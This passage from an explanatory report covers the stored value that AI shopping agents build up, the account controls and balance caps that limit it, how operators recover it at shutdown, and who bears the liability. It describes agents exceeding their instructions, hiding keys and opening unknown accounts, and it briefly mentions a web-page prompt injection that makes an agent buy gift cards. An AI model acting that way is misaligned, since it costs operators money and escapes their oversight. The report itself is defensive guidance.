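| No gift cards or transfers | Value leaving as a code or moving to another account | Ordinary top-ups | A person has to buy any gift cards the company needs |
| Invoices instead of prepayment | Unused prepaid credit | Refund and promotional credit | Credit checks and later bills |
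| Refunds only to the original card | Store credit from returns | Cashback and sale proceeds | The card account must stay open for refunds |
| Fixed payout destination | An agent redirecting payouts | Spending on the platform itself | A person has to change the bank details |
| Maximum balance | A large balance in one account | Balances in other accounts | More frequent top-ups |

The agent's login must not be able to change these settings. An agent with administrator rights can turn gift cards back on or replace the payout account. The operator should keep a separate administrator login and give the agent only the access it needs to place orders.

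Invoicing removes the need for prepaid credit, but it can increase the total loss. An agent with $50 of prepaid API credit and no way to reload has to stop after using $50. With monthly invoicing, a faulty agent might use $500 worth before the operator sees the bill. An operator who chooses invoicing should therefore also ask for a firm usage limit.

### Which settings OpenAI and PayPal offer

OpenAI and PayPal each offer some of these settings. OpenAI bills some API customers monthly, bans transfers of service credit and caps the credit in each account. It chooses the cap itself, so an operator can't simply set it to, say, $50.

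The main PayPal setting that could help is employee permissions. If these separate refunds from withdrawals, an agent that handles customer service could issue refunds without being able to withdraw money. The agent's login also shouldn't be able to link a new bank account or debit card. An operator would have to ask PayPal whether the payout destination can be locked or the balance capped.

Neither company clearly offers the whole list, so an operator should compare each platform's settings with the kind of balance it holds.

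### How a $50 limit works

Suppose a platform caps balances at $50, so it adds an amount *a* to an account that holds *B* only if *B* + *a* ≤ $50. An account that starts at or below $50 can then never exceed it, because every permitted addition leaves at most $50 and every purchase reduces the balance. The amount left at shutdown is therefore at most $50, however long the agent has run.

The earlier agent that added $40 a day accumulated $1,290, including a refund. Under a $50 balance limit, its first top-up would succeed, but the second would fail because it would bring the balance to $80. The agent could add only another $10 until it spent some of the balance.

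The limit has to cover every kind of credit. If it applied only to top-ups, an agent with $50 in the account could receive a $90 refund and end up with $140. The platform also needs somewhere else to send refunds that the limit blocks, preferably the original card.

Payments that arrive together can also exceed the limit. Two $30 top-ups might both pass if the platform checks each one against an empty account before adding either. To prevent this, the platform should also count the total of pending additions, *H*, so the rule becomes *B* + *H* + *a* ≤ $50.

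A balance limit doesn't restrict total spending. Under a $50 limit, an agent could add $40 every morning and spend it every afternoon, putting $1,200 through the account in 30 days. The operator would still find at most $50 at shutdown, but would need a separate budget to limit total spending.

A very low limit can interrupt legitimate work. Suppose an agent uses $5 of API credit an hour, a top-up can take four hours to arrive, and the smallest purchase is $5. The agent needs $20 to keep working while it waits, so it should order more credit when its balance falls to $20. The platform will accept that order only if the limit is at least $25.

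If the platform has no suitable limit, the operator's own software can check the balance and top the account up to $50, while the agent has no payment credential for that platform and can't use any saved card. This protects against unused top-ups nearly as well as a platform limit would, but refunds, promotional credits or sale proceeds can still raise the balance above $50.

### Why several accounts weaken the limit

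A $50 limit on each account allows a total of up to $50 × *n* across the *n* accounts the agent can use. Ten accounts could hold $500, and 26 could hold $1,300, slightly more than the balance in the earlier example.

An agent may open several accounts innocently, for instance if it loses a login and registers again. The card statement may show the same merchant name for all of them, so the issuer can't apply a separate limit to each account. Unredeemed gift cards cause a similar problem, because their value isn't in any account yet.

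Payment limits can have the same weakness. Dakota's payment interface lets customers set spending limits for agents. Dakota warns that without an overall limit on the amount or number of payments, each new payee adds a separate budget. It therefore requires an overall limit before a customer can add a payee.

A platform could do the same for stored balances by applying one $50 limit to all of a company's accounts. It would first have to know which accounts belong to the company, which is difficult if registration requires only an email address. If the balances are on different platforms, the operator would have to add them up itself.

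Stopping the agent from opening accounts is simpler. The operator can open one account at each platform and give the agent no mailbox that can confirm a new registration. The agent would then need another way to receive delivery notices, and it couldn't buy from a new supplier that requires an account until a person opened one.

### Four events compared

The table shows what each control does in four cases. The operator has listed the drill's product ID, and the account is empty before each event. The account settings are those described above, including refunds only to the original card. The last column shows a $50 limit that covers every credit.

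| Event | Category block | AP2 item list | Person approves the basket | Account settings | $50 balance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 drill from a marketplace | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allow it | Allows it |
| $50 gift card from the same marketplace | Usually allows it | Stops it | Stops it if the person recognises it | Stop it if gift cards are off | Has no effect until someone redeems the card, then allows $50 |
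| $100 load to a wallet that many merchants accept | Stops it if the wallet uses the right code | Stops it if the wallet supports AP2 | Stops it if the screen shows a top-up | Stop it if the wallet can turn off loads | Stops it |
| $90 refund as store credit | Has no effect | Has no effect | Has no effect | Stop it | Stops it |

An operator can turn on the category block for most agents with little effort, and it stops many wallet loads. An item list is worth the extra work when the agent buys from a known catalogue. For open-ended shopping, having a person approve unusual baskets is more practical.

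Only the last two columns affect the refund, because a refund involves no charge or basket. If the platform offers neither setting, the operator can leave returns to a person, who can insist on a refund to the card. The agent would still find the faulty drill and prepare the request, but it couldn't accept store credit on the company's behalf.

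## Finding, freezing and recovering a balance at shutdown

Even with these controls in place, an agent may hold money on several platforms when its operator shuts it down. The operator then has to find each balance, stop the agent from using it and recover what it can. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every payee that can hold value.
2. Compare payments with receipts to find top-ups.
3. End the agent's access to each platform.
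4. Freeze transfers and payouts.
5. Record each balance.
6. Refund, withdraw or spend the money.

Listing payees and checking receipts can take a day or more, while an agent can spend a balance in seconds. The operator should therefore keep the list up to date while the agent is working normally. In an emergency, the operator can then end access to the known accounts immediately and look for others afterwards.

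### Finding the balances

The allowlist is a good starting point, but an agent may also have accounts that have never charged its card. Welcome emails, saved passwords and the agent's logs can reveal these. Searching the company's mailboxes for "credit added", "gift card" and "your balance" may find more.

For each platform, the operator subtracts refunds to the card and receipts for goods and services from total card payments. Any remainder is probably stored value. The operator then checks the account page. The figures below are invented, except the marketplace's, which come from the earlier example.

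| Platform | Card payments | Receipts | Difference | Value found | Reason for any mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | $4,800 | $3,600 | $1,200 | $1,290 | $90 refund as store credit |
| API provider | $300 | $240 | $60 | $80 | $20 of free credit |
| Hardware shop | $410 | $410 | $0 | $50 | One receipt is for a gift card |
| Cloud provider | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | Welcome credit |

The operator can find $1,260 of the $1,520 by subtracting receipts from payments. The hardware shop is the easiest to overlook because its payments and receipts match exactly. The operator has to read each line of the receipts to find the gift card, then look for its code in the agent's email or files.

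A difference can also have an ordinary explanation, such as an annual subscription or an order that the supplier hasn't invoiced yet. The account page usually shows which explanation is right.

### Who can freeze what

No single party can freeze everything an agent may have stored.

| Party | What it can freeze | What it can't freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | New charges to the card | A balance that a platform holds |
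| Platform | Logins, orders, transfers and balances in its own accounts | Money that has already left the platform |
| Account owner | The agent's logins and keys, and transfers if the platform has a setting for them | Accounts that the owner can't log in to |
| Court | Money or accounts covered by its order, including another person's | Value that nobody has identified |

The account owner can usually act fastest. It revokes the agent's sessions, keys and recovery access in the order described earlier, then turns off automatic top-ups and cancels pending transfers. Scheduled payouts to the operator's own bank account can continue.

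If the operator can't log in, it has to ask the platform for help. A court order is more realistic for a large sum that has reached someone else's account than for a $50 gift card, because legal fees would soon exceed the card's value.

When the same company issues the credit card and holds the balance, US law limits what it may freeze. The rule and commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) document *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* generally bar a card issuer from taking a consumer's deposits to repay card debt, or from placing a hold on them for that purpose. The rule also protects prepaid accounts. It allows exceptions for court orders and for a security interest that the consumer specifically agreed to.

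### Recording the balance

For each account, the operator should record the balance, its expiry date, the recent transactions and the time of the reading, ideally both before and after ending the agent's access. If the balance falls from $1,290 to $1,100 between the two readings, the agent has probably placed a last order, which the operator may still be able to cancel.

The agent's own records need saving too. An operator that erases the agent's machine straight away may delete unredeemed gift card codes and the only evidence of why the agent bought them. Navoka's automatic erasure could cause this problem unless the user can export the records first.

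A company may not control those records if it rents the agent. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* recommends checking whether contracts with agent platforms and payment processors give the company access to the agent logs and records of intent it would need in a dispute.

### Why the account should stay open

An operator that closes an account to lock an agent out can lose the balance stored there. Under OpenAI's credit terms, for example, an operator that closed an account with $80 of credit would have no general right to a refund and couldn't move the credit to a new account first. The operator should instead delete the agent's keys and use the credit for other work before it expires.

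OpenAI can also suspend a credit balance. That would help if an agent had hidden a key, but it would stop the operator's other projects from using the credit. If the operator has full control of the account, replacing the keys does less damage.

The operator should withdraw any PayPal balance to a linked bank account after checking that the account is its own. The operator also needs to keep a working login until PayPal releases any payments on hold.

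If the operator reports a compromised PayPal account, PayPal may limit the account, which stops the agent but can also delay the operator's withdrawal. The operator should still report it promptly, because the operator may have to bear the cost of any transfers the agent makes before the report.

An open account also receives late credits. In the earlier lamp-selling example, an operator that closed the account after the day 14 payout might have had to pursue the remaining reserve through customer support, without the order history to back its claim.

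Once the account is safe, the operator should ask for a refund to the original card if the platform offers one, and otherwise withdraw the balance. Store credit often can't be refunded or withdrawn, in which case it is best spent on something the company would have bought anyway.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Two US rules largely determine whether a consumer can recover a payment from a bank or card issuer. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both protect people from unauthorised payments, but neither gives much protection to someone whose agent misused a card it was allowed to use.

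Under CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable for any debit card use or transfers that exceed that person's authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Regulation Z treats credit cards in much the same way.

Suppose a user gives an agent a credit card to buy a $90 drill. On Monday, the agent buys the drill and $600 of gift cards. The user notices on Tuesday and tells the issuer at noon that the agent may no longer use the card, but at three o'clock the agent buys another $200 of gift cards. The user owes $690 for Monday. The $200 charge is unauthorised, and the user should owe none of it because the agent made no unauthorised purchases before the notice.

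The notice to the issuer is therefore worth sending even after the operator has frozen the card in an app, because it gives the operator a much stronger claim if a charge still gets through.

| Event | Consumer credit card | Consumer debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its instructions before notice | Cardholder pays | Cardholder pays |
| Agent pays after notice | Cardholder doesn't pay | Cardholder doesn't pay |
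| Thief uses a stolen card | Cardholder pays at most $50 | Cardholder's share depends on how soon they report it |
| Seller never delivers the goods | Cardholder can dispute the charge under Regulation Z | Cardholder relies mainly on the card network's rules |

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) describes the limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised debit card payments. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss pays at most $50. After that, the limit is $500 if the consumer reports within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised payment. The consumer has unlimited liability for losses after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented. Someone else can report for the consumer, but the bank may ask for proof of permission.

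### Is an AI agent a "person"?

The commentary to both rules gives family members and co-workers as examples of people who exceed their authority, and it was not written with AI agents in mind. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* nevertheless considers the point largely settled between customers and their banks. It says that a user who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for the result unless the bank knew of a revocation or breached its own security procedures.

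Regulators seem less certain. In November 2026, a senator asked a US Treasury nominee who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer, and she declined to take a definite position (FedScoop, *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). An operator would be wise to plan on bearing the loss, because Goodwin's reading fits the existing commentary better than the alternative.

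Some banks have written this reading into their contracts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that from 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction by a customer's AI agent as authorised. JPMorgan Chase's updated agreement does much the same from 1 January 2027, although the bank also blocks outside agents from logging in.

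Benton notes that a bank can't use an agreement to make a consumer pay more for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows. If a consumer has told the bank that an agent's authority has ended, a clause that still treats the agent's transfers as authorised seems to conflict with the regulation.

The problem is harder when an attacker manipulates the agent, for example by hiding an instruction on a web page that makes it buy the attacker a gift card with its owner's card. For credit cards, the CFPB's commentary counts a transaction as unauthorised if someone "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which could describe the attacker. For debit cards, its comment covers a person who obtained the card or login through fraud, but this attacker obtained neither, because the agent made the payment. The consumer therefore appears to have the better argument with a credit card, though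 both readings are untested.

### Stored value and the "no benefit" test

An electronic transfer counts as unauthorised only if the consumer also "receives no benefit" from it, according to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. Regulation Z sets the same condition for credit cards.

This condition is awkward to apply to stored value. The operator clearly gains nothing if a stranger uses its card to load $200 into the stranger's own account. But if an agent loads the $200 into the operator's account, the issuer could argue that the operator has received that amount in credit, even if it never wanted any. The operator would probably do better to use the credit or ask the platform for a refund than to claim unauthorised use.

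### The limits of a chargeback

A chargeback is a reversal of a card payment through the card network, usually at the merchant's expense. For consumer credit cards, Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The CFPB gives late delivery, the wrong quantity and delivery to the wrong location as examples, and excludes complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted.

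This kind of dispute is poorly suited to gift cards. If an agent orders a $50 card and the shop emails a working $50 code, the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. The delivery rules don't cover the operator's complaint, which is about the agent.

| What happened | Likely ground for a dispute |
|---|---|
| The code works, but the operator never wanted a gift card | None under the delivery rules |
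| The code never arrives or has no money on it | Seller didn't deliver |
| The shop sends a $25 card instead of a $50 one | Seller didn't deliver as agreed |
| The agent bought the card after the issuer received notice | Unauthorised use |
| The retailer named on the card has gone bankrupt | Possibly non-delivery, within the network's deadline |

If a merchant goes bankrupt, a customer who bought its gift card has 120 days from the date Visa processed the payment to dispute the charge, provided the card has no expiry date, according to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*. In Visa's example, a customer buys a spa's gift card at a grocery shop, Visa processes the payment on 1 November 2021, and the spa later goes bankrupt. The customer has until 1 March 2022 to dispute the charge. Mastercard has a separate rule for such cards when the merchant goes out of business,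 according to Quavo's *Goods or Services Not Provided*.

A cardholder who accepts store credit for a return may still be able to dispute the purchase. Under a dispute guide from Visa (2020), accepting a voucher didn't remove a dispute right the cardholder already had. But a customer who cancelled outside the shop's disclosed policy and received credit as a courtesy had no such right. The guide dates from April 2020, so an operator should ask its issuer whether the position has changed.

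Consumers can also raise a complaint about a purchase against their credit card issuer, but they must first try to settle it with the merchant. The purchase must normally cost more than $50 and take place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. The claim can't exceed what they still owe for the purchase when they first complain, so a consumer who pays the whole bill before complaining may have nothing left to claim in this way.

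This protection can be lost when a balance pays for the goods. In one CFPB example, a consumer buys something for $25 with a card that combines prepaid money and credit. The prepaid balance covers $10 and the credit covers $15, and the protection applies only to the $15. It also doesn't apply to a purchase that an agent funds with a cash advance.

NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), a compliance article for credit unions, notes that Regulation Z lets credit cardholders recover money spent on undelivered goods, but Regulation E doesn't give debit cardholders the same right. They have to rely on the network's rules or the bank's promises.

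Recovering the payment could also create a dispute with the platform. If the issuer returns $200 to the operator while the $200 top-up is still in the store account, the operator has both the refund and the credit. The platform will probably remove the credit and may suspend the account. An operator should therefore withdraw or spend any other money it holds there before it disputes a top-up, and leave the disputed amount untouched.

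### Business accounts

Companies have fewer rights than consumers, although the $50 limit for credit cards generally covers them too. Regulation Z usually focuses on consumers, but CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* confirms that its rules on unauthorised use also apply to business cards.

A company can agree to give up this limit if the issuer has provided ten or more cards for its employees. The issuer can't rely on that exception if the business clearly couldn't use ten cards, for example because it has only three employees. The rule mentions only employees, so it is unclear how it applies to a three-person company with 40 cards for its AI agents. The company should look for a liability clause before it orders a tenth card.

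Cardholders have the right to raise complaints about goods against the card issuer only for consumer credit. For other billing errors on a business card, such as a wrong amount, BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) refers banks to the card issuer's own rules.

Companies also have to object quickly. Banking Exchange's *Defending card issuers against employee embezzlement claims* traces this duty to the older rule that bank customers should inspect their monthly statements. Paying the bill can weaken a claim further. In FindLaw's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc*, the court held that a company had given an employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying the employee's charges. An operator that pays three statements showing a $40 top-up every day could face the same argument.

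Transfers from business bank accounts follow state law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Goodwin explains that when a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by a payment nobody authorised. If the procedure requires a code from the company's phone and an agent can read that code, a transfer the agent makes to load a wallet would probably bind the company.

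### US rules for wallets and gift cards

Once money is on a platform, the holder's rights depend on the type of balance. Regulation E covers more than banks. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), any company that holds an account for a consumer can count as a financial institution, including person-to-person payment services.

Under the CFPB's commentary, a prepaid account must be able to hold money, and its main purpose must be to pay unaffiliated merchants, withdraw cash at ATMs or send money to other people. A personal wallet with these uses can therefore qualify, but a pass-through wallet can't because it holds no money.

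Store balances usually fall outside this definition. The commentary gives the example of a student card linked to two accounts, one for general shopping and one that works only on campus. Only the first is a prepaid account. If a thief spends a consumer's store credit, Regulation E probably doesn't protect the consumer, even though it covered the debit card payment that bought the credit.

A separate part of Regulation E covers gift cards sold for personal use. It generally keeps their funds valid for at least five years and restricts inactivity fees. It gives holders no general right to cash, although some states, including California, require shops to pay out small remaining balances. It mostly excludes promotional and loyalty cards, so an agent's free credit may expire much sooner.

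The US Treasury's prepaid-access rules require certain providers to identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, but don't entitle anyone to a refund. Closed-loop cards, which work only at one merchant or a defined group of merchants, are exempt if they hold no more than $2,000 on any day. A company tracing a $50 store gift card may therefore find that nobody recorded who received it.

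### Electronic money in the European Union

In the EU, a customer can have a legal right to exchange a stored balance for money. The Electronic Money Directive (2009) covers stored value that an issuer provides in exchange for money and that other businesses accept as payment. The issuer must redeem it at full face value whenever the holder asks. The issuer can charge a fee only if the contract provides for one and only in certain cases, such as a request more than a year after the contract ended.

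The directive excludes value that people can use only in the issuer's own shops, within a limited network of sellers or for a very limited range of goods. An operator can therefore demand repayment of €300 held in a licensed wallet, but may have to spend €300 of store credit at the store.

A marketplace balance could fall on either side of this line, depending on how many sellers accept it and what they sell. EU payment law requires a provider that relies on the limited-network exclusion to notify its national regulator if payments exceed €1 million in twelve months. The operator can ask the marketplace or the regulator whether the provider has done so.

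This right isn't limited to consumers, but businesses that accept electronic money from customers have only the redemption rights in their contract, which could affect an agent's sales proceeds. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 to replace the directive as part of a wider reform of payment law, so an operator should check which rules apply before demanding redemption.

### Claims against the agent's provider

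If the bank and the merchant owe nothing, the operator may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled part of the law. Payment statutes don't cover such a claim, so the result depends on the contract, the user's instructions, how the agent interpreted them and what records exist.

A signed AP2 mandate can help show what the user allowed, but it can also damage the operator's case. If the mandate permits up to $200 at a shop and has no item list, a $50 gift card from that shop appears to be within the agent's authority. An operator that wants to recover money spent on unwanted stored value should prohibit such purchases in writing before the agent starts work.

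The card networks have begun to set rules for these providers. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. Goodwin explains that Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Providers that follow these rules are protected from network penalties, but customers can still sue them.

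American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Whether an unwanted gift card counts as an error would depend on the programme's terms. By contrast, Target's customer agreement now treats purchases by AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

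In September, six banks complained that responsibility for agents' mistakes was unclear and that the dispute process left out some of the companies involved (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026). A stored balance illustrates the second complaint because the issuer handles the dispute, but the platform has the money and the agent's provider has the logs.

### A revocation notice that freezes stored value

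An operator has to contact each platform separately. Platforms could instead accept a standard revocation notice that names the agent and its account. A platform that receives the notice would end the agent's access and temporarily block purchases, transfers and payouts from the balance.

Parts of such a system already exist. Stripe notifies the seller when someone revokes a Shared Payment Token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies tell each other when a session ends or someone compromises an account. Both could alert a platform to a problem, but neither includes a standard instruction to hold a customer's balance.

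Banks face a related problem when a customer withdraws an agent's authority. National Law Review advises them to make sure they can act when this happens. Staff would record the agent's name and provider, then change credentials and reset registered devices on request. A marketplace could do the same and add a hold on the balance.

The best argument for the notice is that the platform can stop an agent when the operator can't. If the agent opened the account with a mailbox the operator doesn't know about, the operator can't change the password. A quick freeze could then save the whole $1,290, while an ordinary support request might take days.

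False notices are the main danger. With one, a competitor could freeze a seller's account during its busiest week, or an angry former employee could stop a company from ordering supplies. Let *p* be the chance that a notice is genuine, *L* the loss that a freeze would prevent and *C* the damage from a mistaken freeze. Freezing is worthwhile on average if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*).

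With $1,290 at risk and $200 of damage from a mistake, the platform should act if the notice is more than about 13% likely to be genuine. With only $20 at risk, the threshold is about 91%. The amounts are invented, and the calculation gives both losses equal weight even though they fall on different people. An innocent account holder gets no benefit from the money the system saves for others.

Platforms could reduce false notices by asking the account owner to register a signing key in advance. That wouldn't help with an account the agent opened in secret. The card issuer could instead confirm that the operator's card funded the account, though this wouldn't prove that the operator owns it.

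A more basic objection is that a freeze interferes with customers' property rights. The account might belong to an employee or contain money from several people, and a wallet customer in the EU normally has the right to redeem electronic money at any time. A freeze that lasted until the parties settled their dispute could keep the real owner from the money for months. A limit of, say, 72 hours, extendable only by court order, would be easier to justify. The account holder should also be able to challenge the freeze immediately.

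Small shops may find even this too expensive. They would have to check notices, answer complaints and perhaps pay compensation for mistakes to protect balances that are often below $50. Large platforms and wallets that allow transfers are better places to start, because they hold more money and it can leave faster.

A notice from the registered owner that stops one named agent seems worth supporting, since the owner already has the right to end that access. Freezing the whole account at an outsider's request needs much stronger proof. In the meantime, a company with a large supplier account can negotiate a similar service in its contract, with an emergency contact, a deadline for ending the agent's access and a short hold on any balance.
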